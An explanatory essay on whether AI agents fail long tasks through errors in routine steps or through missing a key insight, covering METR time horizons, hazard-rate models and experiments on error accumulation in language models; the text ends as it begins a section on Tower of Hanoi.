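# Long tasks and hard tasks: many easy steps versus a few steps that need insight

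## Two reasons a task can take a skilled person a long time

A task can take a skilled person many hours for two reasons. It may have many steps that the person already knows how to do, or a few steps that need an idea that is hard to find. An accountant reconciling a year of receipts and a mathematician stuck on a proof can both spend nine hours working.

The difference matters in artificial intelligence (AI) research because researchers often measure a task's difficulty by *human completion time*, the time a skilled person takes to finish it. AI systems tend to do well on short tasks and worse on longer ones. When a system fails at a ten-hour task, it may have made a mistake in one of hundreds of easy steps, or it may never have found the idea that the rest of the task depended on. Better checking might fix mistakes in the easy steps, but it would not supply a missing idea.

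A *routine step* is one that a competent solver knows how to do and nearly always gets right. An *insight step* needs an idea that the solver does not have at the start and may never find.

### A ledger and a chessboard

Adding up a ledger of 500 entries can take a clerk all afternoon, even though it consists of 499 additions that the clerk learned to do at school. *Planning*, or deciding which steps to take, takes only a moment, because the clerk can start at the top and keep a running total. Almost all the time goes to *execution*, or carrying out those steps. A single misread digit makes the total wrong, even if the clerk handles every other entry correctly. The clerk therefore also needs *recovery*, which means noticing an error and repairing it before it ruins the result. For example, the clerk might add the column again from the bottom up, see that the two totals disagree, and find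 the entry responsible. Entry 480 is no harder than entry 3, so halfway through the ledger the clerk knows that half the work remains.

The mutilated chessboard, a puzzle that the philosopher Max Black posed in 1946, is a very different kind of task. The task is to work out whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two neighbouring squares, can cover the 62 squares left on an 8×8 board after two diagonally opposite corners are cut off. The dominoes have exactly the right total area, but someone who starts laying them will end up with squares that no domino fits, rearrange a few pieces, and get stuck again.

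Thirty-one dominoes cannot cover a chessboard that is missing two diagonally opposite corners. Squares that share an edge have different colours, so each domino covers one black square and one white one, and 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. A full board has 32 of each. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, because each step along the diagonal changes both the row and the column by one, and the two colour changes cancel out. If the missing corners are white, 30 white squares and 32 black ones remain.

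Anyone who thinks of counting colours finishes in a minute or so, but thinking of it is the hard part because the question isn't about colour. In *Creative Solutions to Problems*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1999) stated the idea in one sentence: "A domino covers two squares of opposite color." He added that some people will also need to be told that the two missing squares are the same colour.

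### What one idea replaces

A solver without the colouring argument has to search. McCarthy described programs that do this. They are given the puzzle as a logical formula with 256 variables, four for each square, one for each direction in which a domino might stick out of it. They then look for an assignment of true and false that satisfies the formula. Mark Stickel's program ruled out every assignment in 5.3 seconds on a late-1990s computer, so an 8×8 board is evidently small enough for a fast machine to solve without insight.

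Bigger boards are harder for programs of this kind, which rely on resolution, a rule that combines two logical clauses into a third. *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026), a paper on shorter machine-checkable proofs, points out that when the puzzle is written down in the usual way, the length of any resolution proof must grow exponentially with the size of the board. On a 20×20 board, the solver Kissat produces a proof of more than 65 million clauses. The colouring argument for that board differs from the original only in its numbers. The 199 dominoes need 199 squares of each colour, but the board has 198 of one and 200 of the other.

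The same paper then shortens the machine proofs by building human ideas into them. The proofs work across the board column by column, count modulo 3, and prove a lemma once so that a checker can reuse it. For large boards, the whole proof is smaller than the formula that states the problem.

Every step in Kissat's 65 million clauses is routine. So a solver can sometimes solve a problem without an insight by taking enough routine steps. Whether it can take that many depends on how fast the search grows.

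McCarthy held that solving a problem has a creative part and a routine part, and that one can sometimes convey the creative part on its own. His example is a proof by Marvin Minsky that never mentions colour. The diagonal next to a missing corner has two squares. Squares on the same diagonal never share an edge, so dominoes must pair both of these with squares on the next diagonal, which has three. That leaves one square to pair with the diagonal of four, which in turn leaves three to pair with the diagonal of five. Continuing the subtraction leaves two squares, then four, then three, and those last three must pair with squares on the long diagonal of eight. The same count from the other missing corner uses three more squares of the long diagonal, which leaves two of its eight squares uncovered.

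McCarthy gave one veterinarian the opening instruction, to compute how many dominoes project from each diagonal to the next, and it was enough. The instruction supplied the plan, so the veterinarian only had to carry it out. The proof also leaves room to recover from a mistake. Because the board is symmetrical, a count from the far corner should come to three, and any other result would reveal an arithmetic error. Planning does not always require insight, though, since the clerk with the ledger also made a plan and needed no new idea to do it.

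### How close a solver feels to the answer

Psychologists have tried to find this distinction in people's sense of their own progress. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, asked people to rate how close they felt to solving a problem while they worked on it. Every 15 seconds, they marked a line that ran from "cold" to "hot". These warmth ratings should climb if a person gets steadily closer to the solution, but stay low until the end if the solution comes suddenly.

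In the first experiment, 26 volunteers attempted ten problems, and 19 of them gave usable data. Half the problems were multistep, such as measuring out exactly 77 ounces of water with containers of 163, 14, 25 and 11 ounces. The others were classic insight puzzles. In one of these, a gardener must plant four trees so that each is the same distance from every other. The solution is to plant one tree on a mound in the middle of the other three, because no arrangement on flat ground works.

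The second experiment compared insight puzzles with exercises from a school algebra textbook. The 73 students had four minutes for each problem. Before starting, they ranked five problems of each kind by how likely they thought they were to solve them, and estimated their probability of solving each one.

Warmth tended to rise more gradually on the multistep and algebra problems than on the insight puzzles, though with plenty of overlap. Metcalfe and Wiebe measured this difference with a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, where a positive value means that a person's warmth rose more steadily on the non-insight problems. They calculated it in two ways for each experiment and got 0.26 and 0.23 in the first, then 0.35 and 0.32 in the second. The students' predictions showed a sharper contrast between the two kinds of problem.

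| Second experiment | Algebra | Insight puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of success that students predicted | 73% | 59% |
| Share of problems that they solved | 55% | 34% |
| Correlation between a student's own ranking and success | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Correlation between the group's success rate on a problem and a student's success | 0.60 | 0.77 |

Students could predict fairly well which algebra problems they would solve, but when they ranked the insight puzzles by how likely they were to solve them, they did no better than chance. The puzzles did differ in difficulty, and in much the same way for everyone, but the students could not sense the differences. The group's success rate on a puzzle was a good guide to whether any one student would solve it.

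Some of the contrast comes from how Metcalfe and Wiebe picked the puzzles. They took the label "insight" from earlier authors, felt free to drop puzzles that previous participants had described as a grind, and conceded that their criterion was not well defined. The warmth results also cover only the problems that people solved. A four-minute riddle is a limited model of an idea that takes months, which they accepted so that they could study something in a laboratory. Still, the finding about predictions fits the ledger and the chessboard well. After two hours, the clerk knows roughly how many hours are left, while someone working on the chessboard puzzle may be a minute from the answer or nowhere near it.

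### Hours as a unit of difficulty

The best-known use of human completion time in AI comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's *time horizon* as the human completion time at which the system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR predicts that a system with a 50% time horizon of two hours will succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The system may finish much faster. METR gets most of its human times by paying professionals to do the tasks and averaging the times of those who succeed, so the average excludes anyone who looks for an idea and never finds it.

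Adam Scholl (2025), in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, argued that an hour on this scale does not always represent the same amount of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, the mathematical theory of communication, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage. Scholl asked whether there is any coherent sense in which Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard, and it is difficult to think of one. Amundsen's voyage was dangerous and surely demanded some ingenuity, but he knew from the start where he was trying to go, whereas Shannon had to work out what the theory should be about. Scholl also lists tasks that are hard because of the energy they take, such as shovelling a canal across Mexico by oneself. Like the ledger, the canal would take a long time because it requires many simple steps.

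In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), host Daniel Filan raised a similar worry with Rein, a METR researcher. Filan compared multiplying 67 by 34 by hand with solving a separable differential equation. Both take a few minutes for people who know how, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein answered that METR wants to factor out expertise. He said other benchmarks rank problems by how few people can solve them, and AI systems that do very well on those can still fail at errands. He hoped that the time experts take would track something closer to the number of actions a task requires, though he called this "mushy".

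Rein's examples suggest that the method does not quite achieve this. If it did, human completion time would mostly measure the amount of routine work in a task. One of METR's longer tasks is to find a collision in a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm. A collision is two different inputs that give the same output. The solver has to know the published attacks, choose the right one and adapt it. Rein described the task as heavier on expertise than on serial action. A task in such a suite may therefore take ten hours because it has many routine steps or because a few of its steps are hard.

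Some commenters on Scholl's post defended METR by arguing that the time horizon is an empirical trend, which can be useful for prediction even if nobody can derive it from first principles. That seems fair for forecasting within similar tasks, but the trend doesn't explain why a system failed.

### Known tricks and mixed tasks

A step that needs insight from one solver may be routine for another. In *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep*, Bilalić, Graf, Vaci and colleagues (2019) gave the mutilated chessboard problem to chess players and non-players. The players did better and had a weaker "Aha!" experience. A chess player has reason to think about the colours of squares, for example because a bishop always stays on squares of one colour. *Surprise! Why Insightful Solution Is Pleasurable*, a later paper that discusses the experiment, reports that the players had no such advantage on a puzzle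 about eight coins, where chess knowledge does not help.

Metcalfe and Wiebe had already suggested defining an insight problem separately for each person, by whether their warmth ratings jump at the end. McCarthy preferred to define creativity by the solution alone, which avoids having to look inside the solver. In his definition, a solution is creative if it brings in concepts that are absent from the problem and the general knowledge around it. Metcalfe and Wiebe's approach is more useful for comparing people with AI systems, because the two don't know the same tricks. The colouring argument, for example, has been in print for decades, and a language model that learned it from text can repeat it. The puzzle is then about as demanding as a short sum, so human completion time overstates how hard it is for the model.

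Most real work mixes routine steps with steps that need insight. A programmer tracing an intermittent fault does routine checks first, rerunning the program, reading logs and ruling out the usual causes. Then she realizes that two processes are writing to the same file. She then has to change forty function calls and repeat a set of tests, which is routine again. If the job took six hours, her timesheet will not show how much of that time she spent finding the cause and how much she spent changing the calls.

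The distinction also applies to learning. *Short-to-long transfer* means doing well on tasks with more steps than those seen in training. For example, a pupil who has learned Minsky's count on an 8×8 board might carry it out on a 20×20 board, where the method is the same but there are more subtractions to get right. *Easy-to-hard transfer* means doing well on problems harder than those seen in training, whatever their length. Suppose the pupil is next given a board missing several squares of each colour, in equal numbers. Some of these boards are also impossible to cover, but counting colours can't prove it. The pupil needs another idea, which practice on larger boards may not teach.

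### Work that can be divided

A task can also take a long time simply because it involves a lot of work, but METR counts work as one task only if it is a coherent unit that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is therefore "a 1-hour task done 1000 times", in METR's words, rather than a 1,000-hour task. Searching ten million words of text for a few specific details doesn't count as one long task either, because many people could each search a share. METR's typical multi-hour task looks more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

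The ledger is not a long task by this rule, because ten clerks could take 50 entries each, add up the ten subtotals and finish in about a tenth of the time. So METR's benchmark leaves out much ordinary work, such as processing a stack of unrelated invoices or proofreading a long list of names. Routine work can still be a long task if each step needs the previous step's result, as in Minsky's count.

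The rule is reasonable for a benchmark meant to measure how well a system sustains a single line of work. But the ten clerks who divide the ledger still perform 499 additions between them, even though they finish sooner, and one mistake by any of them makes the total wrong. A time horizon does not measure how reliably an AI system would do this kind of work.

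## What probability models predict for each kind of task

A clerk who gets 99.9% of additions right will finish the 500-entry ledger with the correct total about 61% of the time, because all 499 additions have to be right and 0.999^499 is about 0.61. A clerk who gets 99% right will reach the correct total less than 1% of the time.

If p is a solver's *per-step accuracy*, the chance that it gets one step right, then the chance of getting n steps right in a row is p^n. To find how long a task can be before success drops to some rate s, set p^n equal to s and solve for n:

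n = ln(s) / ln(p)

With 99% accuracy, success drops to 50% at about 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, it takes about 693.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this formula for language models in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and argue from it that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. When accuracy is already high, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% lengthens the horizon from 69 steps to 138. The next doubling needs only another quarter of a percentage point, which would hardly show up on a test of single steps.

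The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the task, whatever happened earlier, and that the solver never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues make both assumptions only for illustration. In their experiments, accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because of *self-conditioning*, a model's tendency to make more errors when its earlier errors are in its context.

### Catching mistakes

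Suppose the solver notices and repairs a fraction r of its mistakes before they do any damage. A step now ruins the result only if the solver gets it wrong and then misses the error, so the chance of completing n steps becomes

[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]^n

A clerk with 99% accuracy who catches nine mistakes in ten has an effective accuracy of 99.9%. On the ledger, that raises the chance of a correct total from under 1% to 61%, even though the clerk is no better at adding.

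Checking can also lower accuracy. If the clerk wrongly "corrects" a fraction f of the good entries, effective accuracy becomes p(1 − f) + (1 − p)r. With p at 99%, r at 90% and f at 1%, this comes to 98.9%, slightly worse than not checking. Good entries so outnumber bad ones that the clerk spoils more entries than he fixes, even with a false alarm rate of 1%.

Recovery of this kind lengthens the horizon, but as long as a fixed share of errors goes uncorrected at each step, every added step still reduces the probability of success by the same factor.

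### Waiting for an idea

On the chessboard puzzle, the quantity that matters is the chance q that a single attempt produces the idea. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^k

With q at 1%, it takes 69 looks at the chessboard to reach a 50% chance of success. The same arithmetic brings a 69-step chain with a 1% error rate per step down to a 50% chance of success, because each extra ledger entry is another chance for the clerk to fail.

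If q is zero, the formula gives zero however large k is. Someone who only ever rearranges dominoes may be in this position. It takes many attempts to distinguish a small q from a q of zero. A solver with a 3% chance per attempt will fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time, so even 100 failures do not prove that q is zero, though they make it more likely. Suppose that half the puzzles in a book are impossible for a certain reader, and that the reader has a 10% chance per attempt on the rest. After 20 failures on one puzzle, the chance that it is impossible for that reader rises from 50% to 89%.

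Real attempts at a problem are seldom independent, because a person who has just spent an hour laying dominoes will probably start the next hour with dominoes too. Attempts by different people are closer to independent. Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon built a model of group problem-solving on this basis. In their model, a group is more likely than an individual to solve a problem simply because it has more people, even if talking to each other doesn't help them. Hoppe's *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving* tested the model in two experiments.

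Talking may make a group worse at solving puzzles than the same number of people working alone. In *Models for the Classification of Problems and the Prediction of Group Problem-Solving* (1961), Davis gave word puzzles to individuals and to groups of four, then mathematically pooled the individuals' results into imaginary groups. The imaginary groups did significantly better than the real ones on two of the three puzzles, and Davis concluded that interaction had inhibited problem-solving. One plausible reason is that people who discuss a puzzle start trying the same things, so a group of four makes fewer than four independent attempts.

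### An idea followed by routine work

The programmer who traces a fault to two processes writing to the same file still has forty function calls to change. If she finds the cause with probability q and then has n routine steps to carry out, her chance of success is

q × p^n

Suppose a task requires finding the cause of a problem, with probability q = 60%, and completing n = 200 routine steps, each with probability p = 99.9%. The chance of completing the whole task is q × pⁿ, or about 49%. Perfect execution of the routine steps would raise it only to 60%, while being told the cause would raise it to 82%. Doubling the number of routine steps would lower it to 40%. These effects depend on the separate values of q, p and n, so they can't be calculated from the 49% alone.

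If she can make k attempts to find the cause before she starts on the calls, 1 − (1 − q)^k replaces q. This assumes she recognises the right idea when she has it, which is safe for the colouring argument, since she can prove it in a few lines, but much less safe for a hunch about which experiment to run.

The table compares three situations in which a solver succeeds on 50% of tasks on the first try. In the two that need an idea, the routine work is so easy that the solver never gets it wrong. The solver can always tell whether a try has succeeded.

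| | 69 routine steps at 99% accuracy | An idea with a 50% chance per attempt, on every task | An idea that is obvious on half the tasks and out of reach on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at the first try | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Three tries at the whole task | 88% | 88% | 50% |
| Work divided into thirds, with three tries at each | 97% | 88% | 50% |
| Solver receives the plan | 50% | 100% | 100% |
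| Twice as much routine work | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Relative spread of human times | About an eighth of one step's | About 1 | About 1, among people who find the idea |

With retries, success rises from 50% to 88% both on a chain of routine steps and on a task that needs an idea the solver finds half the time. Retries alone therefore can't distinguish the two, but supplying the plan can. Retries do identify tasks that need an idea out of the solver's reach, because the solver keeps failing on the same ones.

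Dividing the work helps more as a chain gets longer, provided someone can check each piece. At 99% accuracy per step, a run of 690 steps succeeds about once in a thousand tries, so a solver who starts over after each failed run needs about 700,000 steps on average. If the solver instead does ten pieces of 69 steps and repeats each piece until it is right, the average is about 1,400. Without the checks, division only saves time, as it did for the ten clerks who shared the ledger. A task that depends on a single idea can't be divided this way, though several people can look for the idea at once.

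### How widely human times vary

To explain the last row of the table, suppose a task has n similar steps, each taking a person m minutes on average with a standard deviation of d minutes. If the steps vary independently, the total averages nm minutes with a standard deviation of d√n minutes. The relative spread, which is the standard deviation divided by the average, is d/m for one step and (d/m)/√n for the whole task. It is smaller for the whole task because slow steps and quick ones largely cancel out. If single steps vary by 50%, a task with 100 of them varies by 5%, or half an hour on a ten-hour job.

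If a task instead depends on waiting for an idea, and the chance of having it is the same in every minute, the waiting time follows an exponential distribution. Its standard deviation equals its mean, so the relative spread is 1. If the wait averages ten hours, half of the people will have the idea within seven hours and a tenth within about an hour, but another tenth will still be waiting after 23 hours.

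Davis's thesis joins these two cases in one model. It assumes that a solver must complete k independent, equally difficult stages, with a constant chance of completing the current stage at any moment. Solution times then follow a gamma distribution with a relative spread of 1/√k. One stage gives the pure wait for an idea, and a hundred stages give something close to the ledger. Davis estimated the number of stages from the mean and spread of individuals' solution times, and the resulting curves fitted his data on all three puzzles. Gamma curves are flexible, so the fit does not prove that the stages exist, but it suggests a way to sort tasks using only solution times.

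In practice, differences in speed between people do not cancel out over a long task. A clerk who works at half the normal speed is slow on every entry, however long the ledger is. METR's timings are also too sparse to give much information about the spread of completion times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically had about four human attempts per task, which is enough only for a rough average. It also reports that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of tasks and used an expert's value instead.

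### Ord's half-life

Nobody has counted the steps in METR's tasks, but METR does know roughly how many minutes they take people. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed treating each human minute as if it were a step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, borrowed the idea of a *hazard rate* from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. It is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. If the hazard rate is constant, success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, as a radioactive sample does. A system with a 50% horizon of T then succeeds on a task of length t with probability

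0.5^(t/T)

Ord used this model to explain why a system that can do one day's work may be unable to do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 50% horizon also determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. A system with a one-hour 50% horizon would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks of 52 seconds or less.

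Ord used data from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), for which Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR tested AI agents on 170 tasks. They fitted a log-logistic curve, which has two adjustable parameters for each agent. Ord drew exponential curves, which have only one, over the results for six agents. The exponential fitted some agents better and others worse. It did about as well overall, so he preferred it because it was simpler. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord's model gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which he considered close enough given the noise. He said a formal statistical comparison was still needed.

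In the web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord added that every horizon grows by the same factor if and only if the hazard rate falls by that factor at every length. This is true even if the hazard rate is not constant. METR had found that the 50% horizon was doubling every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. If horizons at other success rates were growing at the same pace, systems were improving by failing less often, in the same proportion on short tasks as on long ones.

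Ord took the exponential fit as indirect evidence that tasks may consist of many subtasks in sequence, all of which must succeed, and that agents may not be very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The first idea is reasonable, but the fit is weak evidence about recovery. A solver with 99.9% accuracy per step and no recovery has exactly the same curve as one with 99% accuracy that corrects nine errors in ten.

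An exponential decline in success with task length doesn't show that the subtasks are routine. If every hour of human work contains 69 routine steps that an agent gets right 99% of the time, the agent's success rate halves with each hour. If every hour instead contains one step that needs insight, and the agent gets it right half the time, the half-life is the same.

The exponential model fit human results less well. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard rate would predict a success rate of 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, but that halves the success rate for each doubling of task length rather than for each half-life.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, and noted that the effect could also come from combining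 results from people of different ability. The second explanation turned out to matter for AI agents as well.

### Hamilton's curve and Ord's change of view

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the standard next step up from an exponential. Written in terms of the 50% horizon T, it gives a success rate of

0.5^((t/T)^κ)

The extra parameter κ, called the shape, sets how the hazard rate changes with length. At κ = 1 the rate is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. The rate rises with length if κ is above 1, as it does for an ageing car, and falls if κ is below 1. At κ = 0.6, each doubling of length lowers the hazard rate by about a quarter.

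*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports Hamilton's estimates of the curve's shape parameter as between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. On 4 February 2026, Ord announced in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that he had changed his mind. He was convinced because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone was not enough, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. He also noted that the shape parameter had changed little as models improved over the years. The progress was in the curve's other number, which scales the hazard down at all lengths.

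The curves differ most at the extremes, as the table shows for a solver with a 50% horizon of one hour. The last row is METR's log-logistic curve with a slope (β) of 1. METR's note on modelling assumptions (2026) gives the horizon at success rate s as T(1/s − 1)^(1/β), where T is the 50% horizon.

| Curve | Success at 15 minutes | Success at 4 hours | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (shape 1) | 84% | 6% | 52 seconds |
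| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 74% | 20% | 3 seconds |
| Weibull, shape 0.37 | 66% | 31% | 0.04 seconds |
| Log-logistic, slope 1 | 80% | 20% | 36 seconds |

If an agent and a person have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower shape parameter would be more reliable on tasks longer than that horizon and less reliable on shorter ones.

Claude Opus 4.5's estimated shape was much like that of other AI agents, and its overall hazard level was like people's. This puzzled Ord, who had been quite sure the estimate would show a lower, more human shape. That would have fully explained why the model's 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon only average. He thought the unexpected result might be due to noise, since there is little data on any one model.

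The 99% column deserves very little trust. No one can read a task's instructions in 0.04 seconds, so the curve at that point no longer describes anything a person could do. Ord reported that the log-logistic fitted METR's data slightly better than the Weibull, yet the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long. He called these horizons "deeply uncertain". More data of the same kind may not reduce the uncertainty, because any large suite will contain some faulty tasks. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) points out that if faulty tasks limit the best possible score to 98%, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

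### Do agents get safer as a task goes on?

The title of Ord's post suggests that an agent that has got through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second. If this is true, agents may become more reliable as they work, or failure may be most likely at the start of a long task, when an agent has to choose an approach.

METR's data do not record when a failing run went wrong. Nguyen and Fithian describe each row of the dataset as giving the AI system, the task, the run, the task's human time, and whether the run succeeded. The fitted curve compares success on different tasks, such as one-hour and two-hour tasks. It does not track any agent's progress from the first hour of a task to the second.

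A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the overall hazard rate fall with task length, even if the rate is constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a hazard rate of 0.1 per hour on half the tasks in a suite and 2 per hour on the other half, in the same proportions at every length. At one hour, it succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 14% of the hard ones, which averages 52%. At two hours, it succeeds on 82% and 2%, which averages 42%. If the hazard rate were the same on all tasks, a 52% success rate at one hour would imply 27% at two.

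In this example, the agent's hazard rate stays constant within each task. By two hours it has failed almost all of the hard tasks, so nearly all of its successes are on easy tasks, which keep the average success rate up. Reading the averages as the history of a single task would wrongly suggest that the hazard rate fell from 1.05 per hour at the start to 0.35 after one hour and 0.14 after two. A Weibull curve through the two averages would have a shape parameter of 0.41, not far from Hamilton's figure for people.

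Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 essay. Zhao worked out that if tasks differ in difficulty and the mix is the same at every length, a Weibull curve with a fitted shape of 0.6 is compatible with any shape of 0.6 or more within each task. This is because differences in difficulty can only lower the fitted shape. The same curve could therefore arise whether the agent's hazard falls, stays constant or rises steeply as it works. When Zhao simulated agents with a constant hazard on tasks of varied difficulty, the fitted shape was 0.53.

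METR's curve has the same weakness. If each task has a constant hazard rate, and the rates follow an exponential distribution across tasks with an average of 1/T, then the average success rate on tasks of length t is exactly 1/(1 + t/T). This is the log-logistic curve with a slope of 1.

METR's tasks are probably a mix of long routine jobs and problems that need an idea. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of 228 tasks was for AI systems, using results from 26 of them. The time humans took was a good guide to difficulty overall, but difficulty hardly changed between 2 minutes and 30, where a constant hazard per minute would have multiplied it by 15. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss calculated one 80% horizon for a task of typical difficulty and another for a task picked at random, which might be very hard. The two differed by roughly a factor of ten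 because tasks of equal length vary so much in difficulty. A mix of routine jobs and insight problems would produce this variation, since an agent may be far more likely to fail in an hour of one than in an hour of the other.

### What would separate the explanations

Running each task twice provides some of the missing information. In the half-easy, half-hard example, the agent succeeds on both of two runs at a one-hour task 42% of the time. If every one-hour task had the same 52% chance of success, it would do so only 27% of the time. A single run at a two-hour task has the same 42% success rate, because when the hazard is constant within each task, getting through one hour twice is as likely as getting through two hours once.

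Zhao turned this into a test and applied it to METR's repeated runs. A model should be less likely to succeed twice at a given length than once at double that length if the hazard falls within tasks, and more likely if it rises. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling hazard, and the results for several leading models suggested a rising one. This conclusion depends on assumptions that cannot be checked with METR's data, including that the runs are independent and that the mix of task difficulty does not change with length.

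It also depends on the first hour of a ten-hour task being as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this kind of assumption on a controlled task, a chain of multiplications and additions in which each result feeds into the next. Each of 100 chains had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The language model Qwen3-8B attempted each version eight times. It got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A further experiment traced most of the difference to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

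If real tasks behave like this, part of the extra difficulty of long tasks is present from the start, and a curve of success against length mixes it with the effects of whatever happens during the run. Zhao recommends building tasks of different lengths that begin identically, and recording whether each run is still correct at checkpoints chosen in advance. Recording only the final pass or fail still allows good predictions for similar tasks of medium length, but it doesn't show whether the agent made a slip in a routine step, such as dropping a digit, or never found the key idea.

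## Experiments that add steps without making any step harder

One way to tell a slip in a routine step from a missing idea is to give the solver the idea in advance. If the instructions contain the whole plan and every step is easy, any failure must come from executing the plan. Sinha and colleagues built such a task for language models, and it closely resembles the clerk's ledger.

### A ledger for language models

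The model first receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter English words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. Every turn requires the same work. The words give the model its plan by fixing what to look up and in what order, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge the task needs.

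Sinha and colleagues tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The models answered without writing out any reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. A solver with a constant 99% accuracy would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Qwen3-32B's earlier drop implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn.

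Larger models lasted for more turns, even though extra knowledge or better planning would not have helped with the task. They lasted longer because they were more reliable at looking things up and adding.

### Errors that follow errors

The researchers also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to the total it had last reported, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy on this measure fell as the run went on. Either the models performed worse as the context (the text a model works from when it answers) grew, or their earlier errors made new ones more likely, an effect called self-conditioning.

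Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still lower than on turn 1, so length alone did some harm. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a 2026 follow-up on the same Qwen3 models, cites earlier work in which even added blank space lowered accuracy. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell further. Scale largely removed the harm from length. Three much larger models, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they still got worse when the history contained errors. A plausible reason is that training teaches a model to produce the likeliest continuation of a text, and a transcript full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another one.

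Self-conditioning cannot explain the first error in a run, though, because the context contains no earlier error at that point. The 15-turn figure counts only flawless runs, so it would be the same without self-conditioning. After the first error, if the mistake can still be repaired, self-conditioning makes further mistakes more likely than a repair.

Asking the models to recheck their totals helped only a little. Gemma3 models that wrote out their reasoning did better in early turns, but the checking filled up their context and their accuracy collapsed sooner. Qwen3 models sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better. This both shortens the text and hides old errors, so either could explain the improvement.

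The effect disappeared in Qwen3's thinking models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether none or all of the earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training rewards success rather than plausible continuation. They also note that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, which lets the model treat each turn almost as a new task.

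Something similar to self-conditioning still affects small models that use tools. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that when a call has just failed, its presence in the context makes such a model more likely to repeat it. Retrying within one run therefore helps less than the formula for independent attempts suggests.

### Two thousand additions in one answer

In a second test, the models got all the words at once and had to return only the final sum. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list on which each model was right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not handle more than six words. Thinking models handled far longer lists, but their limits differed greatly. The last column of the table uses the horizon formula, which assumes a constant error rate and no repairs.

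| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

On a test of single additions, GPT-5 would score 99.99% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99.8%, and few people would think the gap important.

A sum is a slightly odd test of long chains, because the numbers can be added in any order and a model could in principle add many of them in parallel. So the researchers also tested models on multiplying chains of two-by-two matrices, which computer scientists generally believe cannot be shortened in this way. The pattern was the same, and without written reasoning no model could reliably multiply even two matrices.

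### Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing

Sinha and colleagues were partly responding to *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a much-debated paper from Apple. It tested thinking models on four kinds of puzzle, making each kind steadily bigger. Two of them make a useful comparison here.

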